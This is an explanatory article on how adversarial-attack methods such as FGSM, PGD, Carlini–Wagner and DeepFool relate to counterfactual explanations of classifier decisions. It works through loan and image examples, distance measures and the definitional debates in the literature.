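# Using adversarial attack methods to generate counterfactual explanations

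## Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different output from the model, made to explain the original output to a person. Security researchers use adversarial examples to find weaknesses in models. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make models' decisions understandable, build counterfactual explanations for people such as refused loan applicants and for the engineers who maintain the models. Both groups search near a real input for another that changes the model's decision, and they can use the same algorithms to do it.

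### Classifiers, gradients and distances

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a loan application as "grant" or "refuse". The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel or an applicant's age, income and debt. The classifier uses these features to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's decision switches from one class to another.

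The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases slightly. An attack or a counterfactual search changes the input while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the data stay fixed.

Deciding whether an input is "nearby" requires a measure of distance, and three are common in this literature. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest single change. If one feature increases by 3 and another by 4, these distances are 7, 5 and 4, respectively. A search that keeps the L1 distance small tends to change only a few features, whereas a limit on the L-infinity distance allows every feature to change at once, as long as none changes by more than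 the limit.

### The origin of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They altered one set of images so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, too small for a viewer to notice.

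Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the images hardly readable, while optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The effect depends on the direction of the change. Some of the altered digits also fooled other models that were not used in the search, though the share ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

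Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* features whose weights have average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every feature by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the score by ε × *m* × *n*. With 100,000 features, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.01, the score moves by 10, although no single feature has changed visibly. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them near any given input for the same trick to work. This gave them a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

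$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label *y*, and θ stands for the model's weights. The attack computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, one digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

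A decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations followed, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still takes the phenomenon as its subject. The attack that matters most for what follows is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of a model's resistance. It turns the single step into many small ones:

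$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The user first fixes a set *S* of allowed changes, such as those with an L-infinity size of at most ε. The search starts at a random point within that range, computes the gradient of the loss, and takes a step of size α. If the step leaves the allowed range, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted point; under an L-infinity limit, it cuts any feature's change of more than ε back to ε. The gradient step and projection then repeat. This attack pushes the input away from its correct class. To reach a specific class, such as approval for a refused applicant, the search takes steps that reduce the loss for that class.

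Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that the method is dependable. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The end points, however, lay far apart. This doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use any of them, but it makes explanation harder, because one input then has many different counterfactuals and the loss gives little reason to prefer any of them.

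### The origin of counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning mainly through a law-review article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote it during a dispute over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They proposed telling people which facts a decision depended on, without explaining how the model works. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant because their income is £30,000, and the applicant learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

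They named three purposes for such a statement: to help the person understand why the decision was made, to give grounds to contest it, and to show what to change to get a different result in future. A single counterfactual can serve more than one of these. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a data-science group in Munich, use the example of an applicant who would have got the credit if they had been one year older and had asked for a larger sum. That applicant might plan to reapply next year or might object to age discrimination, and an engineer at the bank might spot a bug, since asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances.

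*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the idea behind counterfactual explanations to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world closest to ours in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues replaced the closest world with the smallest change to the features. Lewis conceded that similarity between worlds was the weak spot of the theory, and counterfactual explanations have the same weakness because somebody has to choose how to measure distance.

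An experiment in the same article illustrates how much that choice matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one below-average student, plain L2 distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, about twice the maximum on the usual American scale, and barely changed the exam score. Exam scores span a much wider range than grades, but plain L2 distance counts a one-point change in either as equally large, so the search could reach an average prediction with a smaller total change by raising the grade average. With L1 distance, and each feature scaled by how much it typically varies, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, from 18.3 to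 34.9.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Both of that student's counterfactuals reach the target, but only one is useful, so researchers have listed properties that a counterfactual should have. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan to a 25-year-old who earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and has worked for seven years.

A counterfactual is *valid* if the bank's classifier grants the loan to the altered applicant. Its *proximity* is how close the altered applicant is to the real one under the chosen distance measure. If £10,000 more income would be enough, advice to earn £50,000 more is valid but needlessly distant. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) draw this contrast in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers. *Sparsity* is how few features change, which matters because people follow short explanations more easily.

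*Plausibility* is how closely the altered applicant resembles real members of the target class, here people who repaid their loans. *Actionability* is whether the applicant could make the change. For example, an applicant can pay off debt but cannot grow younger. Researchers use the term *recourse* when a counterfactual serves as advice on how to get a better decision.

The search could also return an applicant who is still 25 but has worked for twelve years. This counterfactual is valid because the classifier grants the loan, sparse because only one feature has changed, and close because five more years of employment is a modest change. But it is implausible, because the applicant would have started work at 13, and hardly any borrower in the bank's files will look like that. It is also not actionable, because nobody can add five years of employment without also ageing by five years.

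The search naturally produces such cases. The shortest route across the decision boundary may well run through regions where there are no real applicants, and a search that rewards closeness also tends to stop soon after crossing. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) shows this on synthetic loan data with two features, debt and age. For a conventionally trained classifier, the valid counterfactuals cluster just past the boundary, apart from the borrowers they should resemble.

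In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant finds that declaring two more pets on the form would secure the loan. The change is tiny and easy to make on the form, but it has no bearing on whether the applicant can repay. If the classifier's new answer is wrong, the altered form is an adversarial example. For Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. SLDS LMU's *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations* also notes that an attacker hides the change, while an explainer points it out.

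The remaining property, *faithfulness*, is how accurately a counterfactual reflects what the model has learned and uses. Suppose the bank's classifier decides almost entirely on length of employment. An explanation method that favours typical successful borrowers might return a realistic applicant with a higher income, less debt and a longer employment record. The classifier would approve this applicant, but the changes in income and debt would have contributed almost nothing to the decision. A real applicant who followed the explanation and spent two years paying off debt would have barely improved their chances of getting the loan.

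*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones. A counterfactual *x′* is plausible if it could be a draw from *p*(*x* | *y*⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class *y*⁺, and faithful if it could be a draw from *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* | *y*⁺), the distribution that the model with weights θ has learned for that class. The two requirements coincide only to the extent that the model has learned the true distribution, so a faithful counterfactual for a bad model should look implausible.

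Measurement does not yet cover all of these properties. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, scores validity as a success rate, proximity as a distance, sparsity as the fraction of features that change, and plausibility as the likelihood of the result under a separate statistical model of the data. It has no category for faithfulness. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a longer list of properties that includes, among other additions, robustness, meaning whether a counterfactual still holds after realistic changes to the data and the model.

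### What attack research offers, and what a changed output leaves open

Wachter and colleagues described one well-known attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They pointed out that methods for generating explanations could directly use many of the optimisation techniques developed for attacks. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues later worked out conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent.

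Attack methods are a practical way to generate counterfactuals because researchers have spent years making their searches fast and testing them against defences. PGD needs only the model's gradients. Other attacks need only its outputs, so a bank, for example, could have its classifier explained without disclosing how it works. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains classifiers that work on graphs, or networks of linked items. Explanation methods for these classifiers have traditionally looked for links to delete, and *ATEX-CF* also uses attack strategies to find links that would change a decision if added.

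Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn an image of a 9 into a 7. The basic method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method based on an adversarial attack produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third method, which searches with the help of an image generator, produced something much more like a real 7. All three counterfactuals are valid, because the classifier gave each a very high probability of being a 7, so validity cannot determine which one shows what the classifier has learned about sevens. Realism cannot determine this either, because it may come from the generator.

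In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) describe the apparent paradox that counterfactuals explain something and adversarial examples do not, even if the procedures that generate them are formally equivalent. They answer that an explanation needs features that mean something to the person who receives it, such as income rather than the brightness of a single pixel.

Even with meaningful features, a counterfactual shows only part of what a decision depends on. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white as well as their exam score, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a white student who read only their own explanation would have seen no sign of the same network's bias.

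## How one search produces both

Counterfactual searches and targeted attacks both aim to find an input that is close to the original but produces a chosen output. Researchers in both fields combine these two requirements into one number, the objective, and look for the input that minimizes it.

### The shared objective

For a two-class decision such as a loan, a single score *f* is enough. Suppose the bank's classifier grants the loan when *f* is positive and refuses it when *f* is negative, so that the decision boundary lies where *f* is zero. To find a counterfactual *x′* for an applicant *x*, the search minimises

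$$d(x, x') + \lambda\,\big(f(x') - s\big)^2$$

The first term, *d*, is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. In the second term, *s* is the target score. A target of zero puts the altered applicant on the boundary, where a classifier that converts scores into probabilities would give approval a probability of 50%. The second term is zero when the altered applicant scores exactly *s*, and it grows with the square of the gap between the applicant's score and *s*. The positive number λ sets how heavily that gap counts relative to distance. When λ is tiny, the search hardly leaves the starting point, because moving farther would raise the first term by more than it lowered the second. A large λ takes the search almost all the way to the target.

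Wachter and colleagues solved for *x′*, then repeatedly increased λ and solved again until the output was close enough to the target. The choice of optimiser mattered little because any that could train the network could also run the search. Since a search can end at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they started from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternative explanations.

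An unrestricted search can return invalid values for features that take only a few values. The law-school data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Attack researchers usually limit each feature to its valid range, which would rule out −1.0 but not 0.3. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

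### What the attacks change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed their attack to break a defence that existing attacks could not. It minimises

$$d(x, x') + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

Here *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the score for class *i*, *t* is the target class, and the weight *c* serves the same purpose as λ. The loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, with a minimum of zero. The squared term, by contrast, also penalises a score that goes past *s*. An optional setting makes the search continue until the target class leads by a chosen margin. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

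Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions and found that the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. Cross-entropy, the loss most often suggested in earlier work, did badly. For one poor loss, the average gradient was about 2<sup>−20</sup> at the original image and 2<sup>−1</sup> at the nearest adversarial example. A weight on the loss large enough to move the search away from the original image was therefore far too large by the end, when distance had almost no effect on the search. A counterfactual search that targets a probability instead of a score can have the same problem.

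They also advised using the smallest *c* for which the attack succeeds. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1, and with *c* above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Another version of the attack minimises the number of altered pixels. It begins with every pixel free to change, runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. Applied to a loan form, the same procedure would look for a sparse counterfactual.

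Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did without a weight altogether. They required the decision to change and looked for the smallest change that achieves this. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the boundary is flat and a formula gives the shortest route to it. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so DeepFool works in steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the score at the current point.
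2. It treats the score as a weighted sum with those gradients as weights, and jumps to where the boundary would then be.
3. It repeats this until the decision changes, then lengthens the total change by 2% so that the result doesn't sit exactly on the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool moves the input toward the decision boundary it estimates to be nearest, so the user cannot choose the target class. The resulting change may not be the smallest possible, but it is small and quick to compute. On one digit classifier, the average change had an L2 norm 20% of the image's and took 110 milliseconds to compute, compared with 25% and more than four seconds for the original method of Szegedy and colleagues.

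PGD fits the same pattern. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) treats PGD's allowed range as a distance term that is zero inside the range and infinite outside it, so PGD does not favor closer points within the range. A recourse method can exclude changes that are not actionable in the same way, by making the term infinite for them.

### The linear case

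A linear score shows exactly how these searches are related. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where *w* lists the weight of each feature and *b* is a constant. Write δ for the change, *x′* − *x*, and *m* for the gap between the target score and the current one, *s* − *f*(*x*). With squared L2 distance, the objective becomes

$$\|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,(w\cdot\delta - m)^2$$

At the minimum the gradient with respect to δ is zero, which gives

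$$\delta + \lambda\,(w\cdot\delta - m)\,w = 0$$

The bracket is a single number, so δ must be a multiple of *w*. Substituting δ = *aw* and solving for *a* gives

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda m}{1 + \lambda\|w\|^2}\,w \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w \quad\text{as } \lambda \to \infty$$

With a target score of zero, the step approaches DeepFool's as λ grows. Changing λ changes only the step's length, not its direction. For any finite λ, the altered input falls short of the target score by *m*/(1 + λ‖*w*‖²). A search that aims exactly at the boundary therefore never crosses it, and an applicant who followed its advice exactly would still be refused. Aiming slightly past the boundary solves this, as does the extra 2% that DeepFool adds to its step.

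The Carlini–Wagner attack reaches the boundary with a finite weight. If the two classes have scores *f* and −*f*, its L2 solution is δ = *cw* until *c* reaches *m*/‖*w*‖², at which point the altered input lies exactly on the boundary. Increasing *c* further does not change the solution. The weight can be finite because the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss stays constant right up to the boundary, whereas the gradient of the squared term shrinks as the score nears the target.

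Pawelczyk and colleagues put λ on the distance term instead. Their solution is δ = *mw*/(λ + ‖*w*‖²). As λ shrinks to zero, this tends to the same limit. By this formula, only λ = 0 closes the gap to the target completely, so their 2021 preprint is mistaken in giving λ = ‖*w*‖²/(‖*w*‖² − 1) as an "optimal" value that hits the target exactly. If ‖*w*‖² is 25, for example, that value closes 96% of the gap.

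The version published in 2022 at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, drops this value and bases the equivalence on the limit, which is sound. It still describes raising λ until the score reaches the target, but λ multiplies the distance term, so the user would have to lower it. The objective in *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and colleagues, also puts the weight on the term that controls properties such as distance. Anyone copying a value of λ between papers should first check which term it multiplies.

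### Three distances, three explanations

Suppose a classifier uses only income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, with weights of 3 and 4. It gives an applicant a score of −10, and the target is 0. Each extra £1,000 of income closes 3 points of the gap, and each extra £1,000 of savings closes 4. The best advice depends on the distance that the search keeps small:

| Distance | Extra income | Extra savings | Size of the change under that distance |
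|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | none | £2,500 | 2.5 |
| L2 | £1,200 | £1,600 | 2 |
| L-infinity | about £1,430 | about £1,430 | about 1.43 |

L1 distance weights every £1,000 equally, so the smallest change puts all the money into savings, where it earns the most points. Savings then rise by 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, or £2,500. For L2 distance, the limit derived above gives 10 ÷ 25 times (3, 4), or (1.2, 1.6), so income rises by £1,200 and savings by £1,600. L-infinity distance is the larger of the two changes, so raising income by as much as savings adds no distance, and both rise by 10 ÷ 7, or about £1,430. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' formula for DeepFool under L-infinity distance gives the same answer.

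All three changes bring the score to 0, and all three describe the same classifier. But someone might conclude from the L1 explanation alone that income didn't matter, or from the L-infinity explanation alone that income and savings mattered equally. The L2 changes are proportional to the weights, but the weights depend on the units. If the bank recorded savings in hundreds of pounds, the weight on savings would be 0.4, and the L1 search would raise income by about £3,330 and leave savings unchanged.

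The scaled L1 distance from the law-school experiment removes this dependence on units, because switching units multiplies a feature's change and its typical variation by the same factor. Scaling by typical variation is also a choice, and it makes the advice depend on how widely each feature varies among the people in the data.

### Searching through a generator

The objective so far does not keep the altered applicant realistic. One remedy is to search among the outputs of a generator, a model trained to produce examples that resemble real data. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) used an autoencoder for this. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds a record from the code.

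Their method, C-CHVAE, encodes the applicant, shifts the code slightly, decodes the result and gives it to the classifier. If the decision stays the same, it tries larger shifts. In symbols, with encoder *I*, decoder *G* and classifier decision *h*, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad h\big(G(I(x)+\delta)\big) \neq h(x)$$

The method measures distance between latent codes, so nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. It also holds protected features such as age fixed and lets them influence the decoder, so the proposed changes are typical of people like the applicant.

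The same paper illustrates the aim with a made-up case of a 22-year-old without a college degree who is refused credit. One explanation suggests cutting card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600. Another suggests raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reducing the number of loans elsewhere from five to two. Both might satisfy a classifier, but few people of that age and education have the finances described in the second. In the paper's experiments on real data, plausible counterfactuals tended to be harder to attain, measured by how far the person would have to move up or down in the population's ranking on each feature.

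Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) had used the same principle in an attack. Their natural adversarial examples come from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real data. A separate network, the inverter, finds the latent code of a real input. The attack then searches for the nearest code that the generator turns into an output the classifier labels differently.

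Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that the two methods have the same objective if they share a generator and an inverter and C-CHVAE protects no features. The proof only rewrites the new code as the original code plus a shift δ. They also showed that if the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, and the methods find their answers at distances *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> from the original code, the decoded results are at most *L*(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>) apart.

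### The theorems and the experiments

Pawelczyk and colleagues proved two theorems about methods that search directly on the features. One bounds the distance between a counterfactual from Wachter and colleagues' method and a Carlini–Wagner adversarial example, and the other bounds the counterfactual's distance from a DeepFool example. Both assume local linearity, meaning that the score behaves like a weighted sum of the features throughout the region searched. Under that assumption, the counterfactual and the adversarial example become more alike as the original input gets closer to the decision boundary.

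No measured distance exceeded the bounds, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the bounds can be extremely loose. In the income-and-savings example, setting their λ to 0.01 and *c* to 0.4 puts the two solutions about 0.0008 apart, while the theorem allows about 5,000. The exact solutions in the linear case are a better guide to similarity.

The experiments measured similarity more directly. On synthetic data with two features, DeepFool's results coincided with those of Wachter and colleagues' method, and the Carlini–Wagner results lay close by. The team then used three real data sets:

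- Adult has records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict a bail decision.
- German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications.

They trained two models on each: a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They ranked the features by how each method changed them, then computed the rank correlation between methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

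| Data and classifier | Wachter and colleagues' method against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool | C-CHVAE against natural adversarial examples | Direct search against generator-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88–0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93–0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
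| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues report the highest correlations, 0.90 to 1.00, always between methods of the same family, and the full range within families is only slightly wider. Whether a method searches directly or through a generator therefore predicts its output better than whether its purpose is to attack or to explain.

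However, the set-up made this result more likely. All the methods used L2 distance, although Wachter and colleagues had recommended scaled L1 distance. All could also change any feature, including those that a real applicant could not. C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack used the same autoencoder, so a correlation near 1 is unsurprising. The experiments therefore compare the methods' core searches, without the restrictions that make a counterfactual usable as advice. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the changes, so it can be perfect even when one method's changes are twice as large as the other's.

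The team then asked whether lenders who issue such counterfactuals are tricking their own models. Freiesleben disputes that sharing a search method makes counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same.

### Later work and image models

Leemann and colleagues extended the comparison to three attacks and three recourse methods on four tabular data sets. They used a different test, checking whether a person with the altered features would also get the better outcome from a simulated panel of experts. PGD and a recourse method called DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals at once, usually did best. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool often beat Wachter and colleagues' method. The attacks usually made larger changes, which fits the linear analysis, in which methods can move an input in the same direction but different distances past the boundary.

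The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of search algorithm or distance. This is consistent with the income-and-savings example, because the distance determines which changes an applicant is told about, while Leemann and colleagues measured whether those changes would persuade the panel.

None of these experiments involved images. Pawelczyk and colleagues explained networks with three small hidden layers and tested their bound for generator-based methods with linear encoders and decoders. Their estimate of the stretching factor *L* grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the bound could be too large to be useful for a deep image generator.

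Local linearity may be less of an obstacle. On 1,000 test images from each of two standard data sets, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one. For small changes to images, then, the two kinds of search may well give the same result, but that result may explain little. When Carlini and Wagner started from an entirely black image and searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier label it as each digit, none of the resulting images looked like the digit.

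*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) calls a plain attack impractical for explaining image classifiers that are not robust, meaning that small adversarial changes can easily flip their output. Explanation methods for images have turned to generators instead, but *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) describes the recent ones as largely ad hoc and poorly connected to the original objective. To restore that connection, it proposes probabilistic definitions of counterfactual and adversarial examples and a slightly modified objective that includes an image generator.

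## Why the search yields advice for a loan form and noise for a photograph

On a loan form, a counterfactual search returns advice such as earning £1,200 more and saving £1,600 more. On a photograph, the same search usually returns a copy that looks unchanged, with faint noise spread across it. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) still describes this as a problem for gradient-based searches on images. The reason is partly arithmetic and partly what image classifiers learn. Researchers disagree about what they learn and about whether the noise explains anything.

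### How small changes add up

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these values, every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and the score is 10 short of the decision boundary. The formula from Goodfellow and colleagues gives an increase of 0.01 × 150,528 × ε when every value shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, so an ε of about 0.0066 is enough to reach the boundary. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is about 1.7 levels, too small for a viewer to notice.

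A loan form might have ten fields, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights of average size 5 and the same gap of 10. If all ten fields move in the helpful direction, each has to move by 10 ÷ 50, or a fifth of its range, which is £20,000 for an income field that runs from zero to £100,000. Changes as small as those to the photograph would be enough only if the weights averaged about 150, and such a classifier would reverse its decisions over trivial differences between real applicants.

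An optimised change also gains more over a random one when there are more inputs. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel value went up or down by 0.0066, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.026 instead of 10. For *n* inputs with weights of equal size, an optimised change moves the score √*n* times as far as a typical random one, which is 388 times as far for the photograph and about 3 times for the form.

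Goodfellow and colleagues also tried their attack on a classifier that really is based on a weighted sum, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by ε = 0.25, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern of signs shows exactly which pixels raise the score and which lower it, even though it looks unrelated to 3s and 7s.

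The arithmetic explains only why the change can be so faint. The change looks like noise because of the pattern in the weights. If the weights had traced the outline of a 7, the search would have added a faint 7.

### Distance, impossible images and meaning

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why attacks on images differ from useful counterfactuals. First, attack researchers measure distance in unsuitable ways that mostly favour small changes to many features over larger changes to a few. Second, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

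Browne and Swift rejected both reasons. Against the first, they cited attacks that could make a network misclassify most of the tested images by changing one pixel in each. Such a change is sparse and visible but explains nothing. Against the second, they pointed out that some adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

They attributed the difference to whether the inputs mean anything to people, and hoped that a network's hidden layers might supply more meaningful terms than pixels. In their invented example, the network would have output "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admitted that neurons with such clear meanings seem to be the exception. One neuron that researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

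Freiesleben has good objections to both accounts. The first is that an adversarial image often looks almost identical to the original, so any distance that agrees with human judgement will count the two as close, and a better distance is unlikely to remove the problem. The second is that attackers also target models whose inputs people understand, as in the example of the two extra pets on the loan form, so clear fields let a person read the result but don't determine whether it is an attack.

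### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben proposes two definitions instead:

- A counterfactual to an input *x* is the closest input that gets a different output.
- An adversarial example is any input within a chosen distance of *x* that gets a different output, provided that this output is wrong.

He considers closeness the less important difference, but he requires it because the closest input leaves out unnecessary changes. Suppose a higher income alone would have changed the decision for a female applicant, but the search returns a version of her with a higher income who is also male. She would conclude that gender mattered, although the classifier may have ignored it.

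He argues for the error requirement by imagining a perfect image classifier, which outputs the true label for every input that has one. Starting from a 3, a search can still find a similar-looking 9 that the classifier labels "9", so counterfactuals exist even though nobody can fool the classifier with an adversarial example. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same thing.

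The argument is valid, but it convinces only those who already accept that an adversarial example must be an error. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues drop that condition and define adversarial examples by how small the change is. By their definition, even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples wherever two almost identical images had different true labels. Freiesleben's definition suits security work better, because an attacker gains nothing from a correct output, but the example of the perfect classifier only illustrates this choice of definition.

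Some inputs have no true label, such as smudges between a clear 3 and a clear 9 that people would label differently. The perfect classifier must still output something for each smudge, and any output is compatible with its being perfect. A search that starts from a 3 will normally reach the smudges before any clear 9, so the closest input with a different output will probably be a smudge. The counterfactual is then neither an error nor a recognisable 9. Under Freiesleben's definition, inputs with no true label can never be adversarial, which excludes some well-known attacks. For example, Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, classes nonsense images that networks label with high confidence as adversarial, although they have no true label.

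The same difficulty affects loans. An altered applicant doesn't exist, so nobody can observe the true label, which is whether they repay or default. Freiesleben admits that true labels are often hard to get or unknown. He suggests treating a change as adversarial if it alters features that don't causally affect the outcome, such as the applicant's number of pets. This test works for a loan form when someone knows roughly what causes repayment, but he doubts that causal models suit individual pixels.

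Under these definitions, a photograph with added noise can also be a counterfactual and an adversarial example at once. It is a counterfactual if it is the closest image with a different output, and an adversarial example if it also still plainly shows a panda. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual *explanation* must be presented in a way that a person can understand. This restores much of Browne and Swift's requirement, but it leaves open whether the noise accurately represents the classifier.

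### Patterns that people cannot see

Freiesleben's main explanation for the errors is that real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, so the closest input with a different output probably lies where the classifier had no training data. On this view, the noise changes the output because the classifier hasn't learned to classify such inputs reliably.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the noise can instead expose something the classifier has learned correctly. Let *g*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern is present in an image *x*, and let the label *y* be +1 or −1. They call a pattern useful but non-robust if

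$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

The first condition means the pattern predicts the label on ordinary images. The second means an attacker who picks the worst allowed change δ for each image can reverse the relationship between pattern and label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such a pattern as readily as it uses a tail or an ear.

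To test this, they chose a random class for each photograph in a training set, altered the photograph slightly until a trained classifier output that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships and ships as frogs. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier relying on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer.

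| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the stronger evidence because the visible content in the fixed version could only have lowered the accuracy. Other researchers found that the random version let through a little visible information about the new labels.

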